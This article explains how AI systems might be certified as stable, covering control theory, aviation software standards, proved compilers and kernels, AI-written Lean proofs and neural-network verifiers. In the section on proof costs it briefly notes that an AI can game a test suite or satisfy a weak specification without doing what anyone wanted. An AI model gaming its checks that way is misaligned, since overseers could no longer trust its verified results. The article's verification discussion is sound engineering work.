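# Certifying AI systems against mathematical stability criteria

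## What would it mean to certify an AI system as stable?

A stability certificate for an artificial intelligence (AI) system would be an official finding that the system stays within a stated distance of a condition that someone has examined and accepted. Several researchers and campaigners want regulators to require such a finding before AI is used for critical work, such as running a power grid or driving a car. The mathematics comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a changing system, such as an aircraft in gusty air or a chemical reactor, close to the state its operators want.

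Certifying an AI system is usually compared to certifying an aircraft as airworthy. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees the design, production and airworthiness of civil aircraft. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) explains that Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations governs how a new type of aircraft is certified, and Part 25 sets the standards for transport aeroplanes. A manufacturer must demonstrate that its aircraft meets those standards, and showing that it flies well is not enough. People who want the same for AI are asking for a standard written before the test and an authority that can refuse certification. They propose a stability criterion as the standard.

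### Stability in one variable

Take a system whose whole condition at time t is a single number, x(t). Control engineers call this number the state. Let zero be the accepted condition, and suppose that at each step the system keeps nine-tenths of its distance from zero:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t)

Push x to 10 and it moves to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and drops below 1 at the twenty-second step.

A system is stable if, when it starts near an accepted state, it stays near or returns to that state after a disturbance. Strictly, for any margin around zero, however small, x must stay inside the margin forever if it starts close enough to zero. In the example, starting anywhere inside the margin is close enough, because x never moves away from zero. Asymptotic stability also requires x to shrink towards zero over time. The system x(t+1) = x(t) is stable, because a small push has only a small effect. It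 is not asymptotically stable, because x never returns to zero after a push, so a push to 10 leaves it at 10 forever.

No simulation can prove that a system will stay stable for ever, but in 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to do so. A Lyapunov function computes a non-negative number from a system's state. If that number is guaranteed to decrease over time, the system is stable. Here V = x² works, because one step turns V into (0.9x)², or 0.81x², so V falls by 19% at every step from every starting point. The University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?* compares a stable system to a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stays there; V corresponds to the ball's height. MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* explains that if V always falls, the system can never reach the unsafe conditions associated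 with higher values. V was easy to guess in this case, but for realistic systems Jun Liu, the applied mathematician who leads the Waterloo work, calls the search "often a notoriously difficult task".

Real systems also get pushed again and again. Add a disturbance d(t) of at most 0.1 in either direction at each step:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + d(t)

In the worst case, all the pushes go the same way, and their surviving effects add up to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The effect of the starting point fades out, so x ends within 1 of zero wherever it began (strictly, its distance from zero can approach 1 from above without quite getting there). This property is called input-to-state stability. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the general form, in which the state eventually stays within a bound that depends only on the largest disturbance, wherever it started.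 In this example the bound is ten times the disturbance, so pushes of 0.2 would widen the band to 2. V still falls whenever x is more than 1 from zero, even against the worst push, but it may rise inside the band. A certificate for a system under disturbance can therefore guarantee only that the system ends up in a band around the accepted state, not that it returns to that state.

If we change 0.9 to 1.05 and remove the disturbance, zero is still a resting point, but any departure from it grows by 5% a step. Starting from 0.01, x exceeds 10 after 142 steps and keeps growing. But it stays below 0.1 for the first 47 steps, so an inspector who watched for 40 steps with a tolerance of 0.1 would have passed the system.

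### Testing, verification and certification

That inspector was testing, which means running a finite number of cases and checking the results. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a system meets a specification for every input in its operating domain. The specification is a precise statement of the property the system must have, and the operating domain is the set of inputs and conditions the claim is meant to cover. The argument that V falls by 19% is a very short formal verification, since it covers every x.

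A proof can come from an untrustworthy source as long as something reliable checks it. Liu's team trained a neural network to produce Lyapunov functions, then used a separate, logic-based program to verify that the functions met the mathematical conditions.

Testing can sometimes support a general claim too, but this requires assumptions about how the tested cases relate to the untested ones. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski treat model evaluation as an inference from some tasks to a whole family of tasks. They work out when one set of tests can certify a model across several environments at once, and the number of tests needed depends on how widely spread those environments are.

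Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets a standard. The body may base its decision on flight tests, proofs, paperwork or all three, but even a flawless proof does not certify a product unless an authority accepts it. A proposal to certify AI as stable therefore has to answer three independent questions: whether anyone can prove the property, whether it is the right property, and whether a regulator could enforce it.

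### What is it that drifts?

Advocates of certification usually want protection against drift, meaning movement away from what someone validated. The word covers movement in three places.

The data an AI system receives can drift away from the data it was trained on, even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that learned to spot card fraud from last year's purchases is then used on this year's. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the performance of data-based systems degrades rapidly outside their training conditions, and how even minor changes in the data can matter a great deal.

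A model's weights can also drift. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They keep changing if the model continues to learn after release.

An AI system's behaviour, or the goals that behaviour serves, can also drift even when every weight is frozen. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, receives the result of each action as part of its next input. By the hundredth action, it may be responding to a history unlike anything its developers examined.

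Controlling one of these does not control the others. If a bank freezes its fraud model, the weights obey x(t+1) = x(t), the stable rule from above. The proof takes one line, but it has no bearing on whether fraudsters have changed their methods. Conversely, a model's weights may change a lot while its answers stay the same.

People outside control theory use "stability" to mean other things. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a stability metric measures whether performance stays consistent when inputs shift or become noisy, or when developers retrain the model. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) equates stability with the reproducibility of accountable system behaviour, supported by documentation, logs and version control. Ullrich and colleagues note that even the technical literature uses the word in two ways, for insensitivity to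 a change of dataset and for stability as control engineers understand it. All of these properties are reasonable to want, but a vendor could describe a product as stable when it has only one of them.

### The five things a certificate must state

A usable certificate avoids the problem by stating what it covers. It must specify five things, and the one-variable system with disturbances is simple enough that we can give all five.

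| Element | Entry for the one-variable system |
|---|---|
| System and version | The rule x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + d(t), with the factor at exactly 0.9 |
| Property | x ends within 1 of zero |
| Operating domain | Any starting value; pushes of at most 0.1 per step |
| Kind of evidence | Mathematical proof |
| When it lapses | When the factor changes, or when a push exceeds 0.1 |

Most of the difficulty in certifying an AI system is in defining the property. "x ends within 1 of zero" names a state (x), a reference point (zero) and a distance (1), and a claim of stability is neither true nor false until all three are specified. For a language model, the state might be its weights, its accuracy on some set of questions, or the share of dangerous requests it refuses, and a model can be stable in one of these while it drifts in another. Zero is a harmless reference point in the toy system, but a generative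 model with all its weights at zero is a destroyed model, as Nagaraj (2026) notes in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, so a useful bound has to measure distance from a validated setting instead. A system can also be stable around a bad reference point. For example, a medical chatbot that returns to the same wrong dose after every correction is asymptotically stable around an error. When the state is a number, distance can be calculated by subtraction, but written replies cannot be subtracted, so someone has to define how far apart two of them are.

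Leaving out the operating domain can be just as damaging. If the undisturbed rule gains a small extra term and becomes x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1x(t)³, a system that starts at 0.99 returns to zero, but one that starts at 1.01 moves away and never returns. The set of starting states from which a system is guaranteed to return to its target state is its region of attraction, which here runs from −1 to 1, not including the end points. A certificate of stability that omitted this region would be badly wrong for the start at 1.01.

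Aviation's rules on evidence and expiry are worth copying. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) covers two of its standards: DO-178C, for aircraft software, and DO-330, for the software tools that engineers use in getting an aircraft certified. Under DO-178C, evidence has to support the particular objective for which the applicant cites it and survive review by someone other than the person who produced it, so a test report is not sufficient just because it is on file.

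Under DO-330, a tool's approval carries over to a new use if the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all identical. If only the surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent, or the approval lapses. If the tool itself has changed, it must be requalified, and an analysis of the change determines how much of the old evidence still counts. In Zietsman's reading, a change matters if it affects the link between the tool's output and what the certification was meant to establish, regardless of the change's size. In the toy system, for example, moving the factor from 0.9 to 1.05 is a small edit that voids the whole certificate.

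Zietsman would apply the logic of DO-178C to the written instructions and policies that govern an AI system, not to the model itself. Aviation experts have concluded that DO-178C does not work for machine learning, where the link between requirements and behaviour is statistical. The rule on expiry seems to apply more widely, because any certificate for a system that its developer updates every few weeks needs such a rule.

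### Who is proposing what

Proposals to certify AI mathematically fall into four families. The first applies control theory to the model itself. In *Controllable AI* (2026), Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could use certificates that state the conditions under which they fail, alongside ordinary benchmark scores. The second puts bounds on models that update themselves. In Nagaraj's version, a firm proves a stability condition again each time it changes the configuration. In the third, which is statistical, an authority sets an acceptable failure rate and an operating domain, and testers then put an upper bound on the true rate. Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) belongs to this family. The fourth, proof-based safety, requires a mathematical demonstration that a system meets a safety specification. Its advocates include the guaranteed safe AI research programme and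 Shafto, Ono and Kominers, who argue in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (2026) that mathematical verification must become a national mission.

Only the first two families concern stability in the control engineering sense. A bound on a failure rate is a claim about how often something goes wrong, and a safety proof may concern a property unrelated to returning to a reference state. Campaigners tend to draw on all four families at once.

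### The "Stable-Worthiness" proposal

*Stable-Worthiness*, an undated advocacy paper from the Stability Engineering Institute, takes the aircraft analogy almost literally. It calls for a new certificate for autonomous AI agents, which it terms "actants". An agent would have to show that it can take part safely in an environment full of other agents "while remaining inside its certified stability envelope". Developers could still make their own claims about capability, but an independent party would have to certify an agent's stability before it could attach to a shared network, the "GUDIYA Grid".

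The Institute gives its reasons in *Are You Ecosystem-Worthy?*. It argues that regulators of drugs, aircraft, reactors and financial products eventually stopped asking whether a product worked and began asking whether its effects on everyone else were acceptable. Software avoided this scrutiny because its failures mostly stayed local, but agents that share databases, programming interfaces and cloud services can pass their failures on. Elsewhere the Institute applies the idea to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, and suggests that such releases may in future need certification as well as demonstrations.

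The evidence would come from a simulator that the Institute describes in *The Cognitive Wind Tunnel Simulator*. Testers would raise an agent's workload, connect it to more agents and services, inject delays, let it plan and set its own sub-goals, attach it to shared infrastructure, and run it among thousands of other agents. The tests would produce a certificate. The sample certificate lists gain class G6, coupling class C4, recursion class R3, autonomy class A3, and a synchronisation tolerance of "2 Pulses". An agent would keep its certificate after an upgrade that left the envelope unchanged, but would need partial recertification if the upgrade expanded the envelope and full recertification if it changed the agent's "behavioral topology".

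Of the five elements, the plan for expiry is the most developed, and it resembles the DO-330 cases. The property is missing, because the Institute names no state variable and gives no units. Nobody can tell what separates G6 from G5 or how long a pulse lasts. The definitions are also circular: an agent is stable-worthy if it stays inside its envelope, and the envelope is the region within which it has shown itself stable-worthy. The simulator paper partly fixes this by defining the maximum gain as the highest level before instability appears, but it leaves "instability" undefined. The tests are questions ("Does oscillation emerge?") with no measurements or pass marks. The Institute says that the simulator's purpose is discovery and not pass or fail, yet the sample certificate in the same paper is marked "Approved". The Institute does not say which body would approve a system, or against what.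 The proposal contains no counterpart to Part 25, which aircraft manufacturers have to comply with.

The underlying worry about connected agents is still sound, and control theory can express it exactly. Suppose two copies of the stable system each feed a fifth of their value into the other, so that x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.2y(t), and the same with x and y exchanged. Each is stable alone, but if both start at 1, they move to 1.1, then 1.21, and grow without limit. Sontag shows that input-to-state stable systems connected in a one-way chain always form a stable whole, and that systems connected in a loop do so under suitable conditions on how strongly each responds to the other. In this example, the pair settles back to zero if the feed is below 0.1, and almost any disturbance grows if it is above 0.1. A "coupling class C4" would have to stand for a threshold of that kind, in stated units, before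 anyone could test an agent against it.

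## How is ordinary software certified against formal properties?

Aviation authorities certify a complete aircraft or engine rather than the software alone, because experience has shown that many hazards come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The software requirements therefore start from what could happen to the aircraft.

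### From hazards to software requirements

Suppose a computer on an airliner pumps fuel between tanks. Safety engineers ask what would happen if it stopped pumping, pumped the wrong amount, or pumped when it should not. They assign each outcome, called a failure condition, to a severity class that determines how often it may happen. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition would kill many people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. It must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. When engineers calculate a probability, the guideline is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in a billion hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophe either, so engineers add backups and monitors until it would take several independent failures to cause one.

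The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophe proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA still uses the number because the aircraft built under it have been acceptably safe. It also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A regulator setting a similar figure for a new kind of AI system would have no accident record to start from.

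For a simple component, engineers can test every case. The FAA accepts that this is impossible for complex systems, and allows applicants to rely on development assurance instead, meaning a disciplined process for finding and removing design errors. For software, the usual process is DO-178C. It is one acceptable route among others, but under FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who takes it should meet every objective for the level assigned to the software. The level follows from the worst failure condition to which the software could contribute. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, gives the number of objectives at each level:

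| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour for the condition | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |

The objectives concern requirements, code, tests and records. Developers must trace each software requirement back to a system requirement, and trace the code back to the software requirements. Someone other than the developer must carry out some of the checks. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a valve opens when the left tank is low and the pump is on, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one for each condition being false while the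 other is true. Rushby notes that measuring coverage also exposes vague requirements and unreachable code, since tests written from a vague requirement will leave some branches of the code unexecuted.

It would be easy to read the table as meaning that 71 objectives buy a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. But DO-178C does not measure a software failure rate at all, and nobody could run the billions of hours of tests needed to measure one that low. The limit applies to the failure condition on the aircraft, while the objectives are about whether the code is correct. Rushby calls the gap between them a conundrum and offers a way to bridge it. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Then:

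P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and typically require enough random testing to show that the second is below 10⁻³. Aviation in effect sets the second factor to 1, so it relies entirely on the development process to make imperfection unlikely. Rushby doubted that the process gets the probability of imperfection down to 10⁻⁹. In-flight incidents suggested a failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If the heavy testing of whole aircraft keeps the second factor below 10⁻³, the process may be reducing the first only to about 10⁻⁴. These estimates are rough, but they show how little anyone knew about why a successful standard worked.

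Rushby found from incident reports that essentially all flight software failures came from bad requirements, which the software implemented correctly, and none from programming errors. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened after Rushby wrote, fit the same pattern. In those crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

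### Proof in place of tests

Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects following DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development. DO-333, the standard's formal-methods supplement, lets an applicant prove that code meets a requirement instead of testing it. The analysis method must be sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but must never miss an error of the kind it looks for.

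Airbus has used proofs in this way for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. In ordinary unit testing, an engineer runs each small function on a selection of inputs. In what Airbus calls unit proof, the engineer writes down in logic what the function must guarantee and what it may assume about its inputs, then writes the function in C. A tool then tries to prove that the guarantee holds for every permitted input. Moy and Ledinot say that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes later changes easier to verify.

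Code coverage measures which code the tests have run, so it doesn't apply to a proof. DO-333 instead requires engineers to show that they have proved every requirement and justified every assumption, that the requirements specify an output for every input, that data flows only as designed, and that all code traces to a requirement. A tool can find an input with no specified output, but no formal method can find every missing requirement.

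Airbus still tests its software because its high-level requirements are written in ordinary language. Engineers test that the pieces work together, meet their deadlines and run properly on the real hardware. The proofs are about the C code, but the aircraft runs machine code compiled from it. Airbus therefore also has to analyse the compiler's output to show that what it proved about the C code still holds for the machine code.

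### A proved compiler and a proved operating-system kernel

A compiler bug can put an error into a program that someone has proved correct. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, researchers who fed randomly generated programs to C compilers reported more than 325 unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. By early 2011, the only exception was the development version of CompCert, a compiler that comes with a correctness proof, even though the researchers had spent six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code.

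CompCert's central theorem covers every source program that is free of undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array. If the compiler produces machine-level code for such a program without reporting an error, then the source program allows the code's observable behaviour. Observable behaviour includes inputs, outputs and whether the program finishes, but not how long it takes or how much memory it uses. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. Ordinary testing is therefore needed to check whether CompCert accepts useful programs.

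CompCert uses an unproved algorithm to decide which values to keep in the processor's fast registers, and a small proved checker stops the compilation if the result is wrong. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, as with the neural network that proposed Lyapunov functions at Waterloo.

Regulated industries use CompCert. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome builds reactor-protection software. Engineers draw a diagram, and a program turns it into C. A verifier that shares no code with that program then checks every block and connection in the C code against the diagram before CompCert compiles the code. Framatome avoids CompCert's unproved extensions.

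seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its main proof is that the C code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing else. The table compares the two projects, using figures from Leroy and from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and the list of assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| | CompCert (2009) | seL4 (2009) |
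|---|---|---|
| Property proved | Compiled code does only what the source allows | C code does exactly what the specification describes |
| Outside the proof | Parsing, assembling and linking; the tools that build CompCert itself | Assembly code, boot code, hardware, devices that write directly to memory |
| Size of proof | 42,000 lines, including the compiler itself | 200,000 lines, for 7,500 lines of C |
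| Effort | About 3 person-years | About 25 person-years, including design and new tools |

Later proofs for some versions of seL4 extend the result to the machine code and show that one program cannot read or change another's data without permission. The secrecy proof does not cover timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

Testing and student projects found 16 bugs in seL4 before verification of its C code began, and verification found another 144. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use since then. Over the same period, the project found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the parts that rest on assumptions about hardware. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, note that CompCert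 has also had bugs, some of which could produce wrong code without warning. They trace the possible causes to assumptions in the proof, such as its mathematical model of the processor.

A certificate based on a proof should list the proof's assumptions, because any remaining failures will come from them. The seL4 team also tests code it has already proved correct, to check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted.

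### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to rule out certifying software against formal properties. The theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behavior, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

No tool can decide, for every program, whether it ever opens a certain valve. Suppose such a tool existed. For any program P that has no access to the valve, we could write a new program that runs P and opens the valve if P finishes. Running the tool on the new program would then determine whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

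The theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but it is often easy to prove something about one particular program. For example, a loop that starts with a whole number n, subtracts 1 on each pass and stops at zero must end, because n is never negative and falls on every pass. This is nearly the same as the Lyapunov function argument, with n in place of V.

Because of Rice's theorem, verification tools sometimes fail to reach a verdict. Leroy notes that no algorithm can always decide whether compiled code matches its source, so a sound checker will sometimes reject a correct translation. This is inconvenient but safe, because the engineer can rewrite the code in a form the tool can handle. Engineers who need a proof also avoid constructions that are hard to verify. Berard and Kreckel mention that nuclear standards forbid the most critical software from using recursion,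 in which a function calls itself, or requesting memory as it runs.

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Until recently, the main objection to proving software correct was the labour. At CompCert's pace, one person wrote about 14,000 lines a year. AI has made the work much faster. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, gives an example from mathematics in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). One mathematician working with an AI agent took three weeks to write a full machine-checked proof of the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The proof was 25,000 lines of Lean, which would have taken one person nearly two years at CompCert's pace. Line counts are a crude measure, but the previous machine-checked proof of the theorem took dozens of contributors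 more than a year.

Software seldom comes with an agreed statement of what it should do, unlike the Prime Number Theorem, whose meaning was not in dispute. The best software cases of 2026 show how much certification depends on such a statement.

De Moura describes one of them, in which Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data and decompressing the result gives back the original, at every compression level. The first version of the theorem covered only data smaller than a gigabyte, but a version that Lean (2026) published in June covers any size the caller allows. The proof applies to the Lean version, not to the C code that most computers run.

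The theorem would also be satisfied by a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. It does not require the output to be smaller than the input, or to be in a format that other programs can read. The evidence on format comes from the tests. De Moura argues that an AI can game a test suite but not a proof. That is right about the proof, but an AI could still satisfy a weak specification without doing what anyone wanted.

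Someone then used Claude to test the verified library with more than 105 million runs on hostile inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the application code, which is remarkable for a program of this type. But the tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

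AI can write both specifications and proofs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that studies a codebase, writes specifications for it and tries to prove them. On three real codebases, the system produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems, and it found bugs in a drone autopilot. Someone still has to judge whether the theorems cover the properties that matter, so the number of theorems is not a good measure of safety.

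Judging whether a theorem states the intended property takes time and skill. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, reports that Claude wrote proofs with little human involvement, but that people may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean to be sure that the theorems about a full protocol mean what they should. Succinct found this audit much easier than checking the original argument by hand. In CompCert, about 76% of the 42,000 lines are proof, which a machine can check, and about 10% are definitions of what the programming languages mean, which only people can review.

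Writing proofs now takes much less effort, and redoing them after each change to the software should too. People still have to choose the property, review its formal statement and check the assumptions against real hardware, though AI can help with some of this. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that a fast version always gives the same answers. A failed proof can also reveal a requirement that contradicts another or omits a case.

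For aviation, making proofs easier mostly improves the checking of code against its requirements, which already worked. If Rushby is right that flight software fails because of its requirements, proving more code correct against them will prevent few accidents unless engineers also use the proof tools on the requirements themselves. The problem is harder for machine learning. Because developers train a model on examples, it is difficult to trace the result to detailed requirements, according to FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024). Aviation bodies are working on separate standards for machine learning.

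## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

The program that runs a neural network is short. It repeatedly multiplies numbers, adds them up and applies a simple function. Two networks with the same layout can share every line of this code, even if one finds tumours in scans and the other recognises road signs. They differ in their weights, so reading the code reveals very little about what either network will do.

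*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a test of seven general-purpose software verifiers on neural-network code. Each verifier had 900 seconds for each of 912 problems. About 12% of the runs gave a correct verdict and 3% gave a wrong one. In the rest, the verifier ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error or returned "unknown".

Specialised verifiers treat the network, including its weights, as a fixed mathematical function and prove that every input in a given region produces an output in another given region. For an image classifier, the input region might contain every version of a photograph of a car in which each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, has changed by at most 2. The output region contains every set of scores in which "car" still has the highest score. Keeping the same top label under such small changes is called local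 robustness.

Local robustness is a static kind of stability. As in the one-variable system with disturbances, a bounded disturbance has a bounded effect. But the network computes its answer only once, so it cannot later return to an accepted state. When a network's output affects its next input, as in a robot, the proof has to cover the whole feedback loop. The guarantee also applies only to the neighbourhood of one photograph, so each photograph needs its own proof.

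### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A unit is active when its input is positive. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 3.

The simplest method, called bound propagation, is to work out the range of each quantity one layer at a time. Since x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, h1 lies between 0 and 2, and so does h2. So y ≤ 4, which is true but does not prove the specification. The bound is loose because h1 reaches 2 only if x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 2 only if x2 = −1. The intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x2.

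Branch and bound gets a better answer by splitting the problem into cases:

- If h1 is inactive, then y = h2, which is at most 2. This case needs no further work.
- If h1 is active, the intervals still allow y = 4, so we split again on h2. If h2 is inactive, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If both are active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is also at most 2.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y ≤ 2 everywhere and the specification holds. The bound can't be improved, because y = 2 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

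We can also tighten the bounds without splitting. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. If we replace both units by that line, we get

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

This bound is just tight enough to prove the specification, because the lines are expressed in terms of x2, which then cancels out. The leading verifiers combine the two ideas by computing linear bounds like this one and splitting cases only where the bounds are too loose.

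Interval bounds are sound in the sense that DO-333 requires, so they never prove a false property. But they are not complete. A complete method can prove every true property given enough time, and interval bounds could not prove y ≤ 3, even though it is true. Splitting on every unit makes the method complete, because each remaining case contains only linear formulas, which are easy to solve exactly. If the specification had been y ≤ 1.5, the search would have found a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

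### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Each unit is either active or inactive, so two units have at most four combinations. With 300 units there can be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to go through.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that usually avoids most of them, and that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the algorithm to image networks, explains that the original algorithm lets a ReLU's input and output disagree at first and repairs the mismatch later. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), this often allows the algorithm to ignore many ReLUs.

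The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is a much more useful claim than robustness around one example because it covers a whole region of possible encounters. It could be written down because each input is a physical quantity with a known meaning.

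Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check, and many of the proofs took the fastest tools about two seconds. The three tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The exercise is now routine enough that MathWorks provides a worked example for MATLAB users, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

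The Reluplex researchers also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but that a fast method of settling every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these problems asks whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true together. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) then outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Build one such unit per condition and add up their outputs. The total can be zero only if all the conditions can hold at once, so a verifier that proves "the total is always above zero" has solved the logic problem. (A real encoding needs extra units to exclude inputs between 0 and 1.)

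NP-completeness is a weaker obstacle than Rice's theorem because complete verification methods for ReLU networks exist. These methods are slow in the worst case, but many individual networks are easy to verify.

### The verification competitions

Verification researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

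α,β-CROWN, which a team led from the University of Illinois develops, has won the last two competitions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it solved 2,575 problems in the main track. The 2026 track was larger. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182.

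Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second in 2026 and solved 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The next tool, PyRAT, solved 79%.

The overall percentages hide large differences between kinds of network:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
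| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying images into 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

For the transformers and CIFAR-100, the benchmark excludes images that a simple method could verify, so the shares solved are not success rates for ordinary images.

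VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved every problem about it. The size of the input region matters at least as much as the size of the network, and some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. In another benchmark, MetaRoom, a robot's camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so we can conclude little from these proofs about a robot that drives across a room.

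Networks trained to be provable over larger regions are less accurate. Kaulen contributed six image classifiers that he had trained to be provable. One of them, trained for colour changes of up to 2 out of 255, classified 83.5% of unmodified test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no permitted change would alter the correct answer. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 out of 255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image, and for one of the six networks it ran out of time on 14% of the images.

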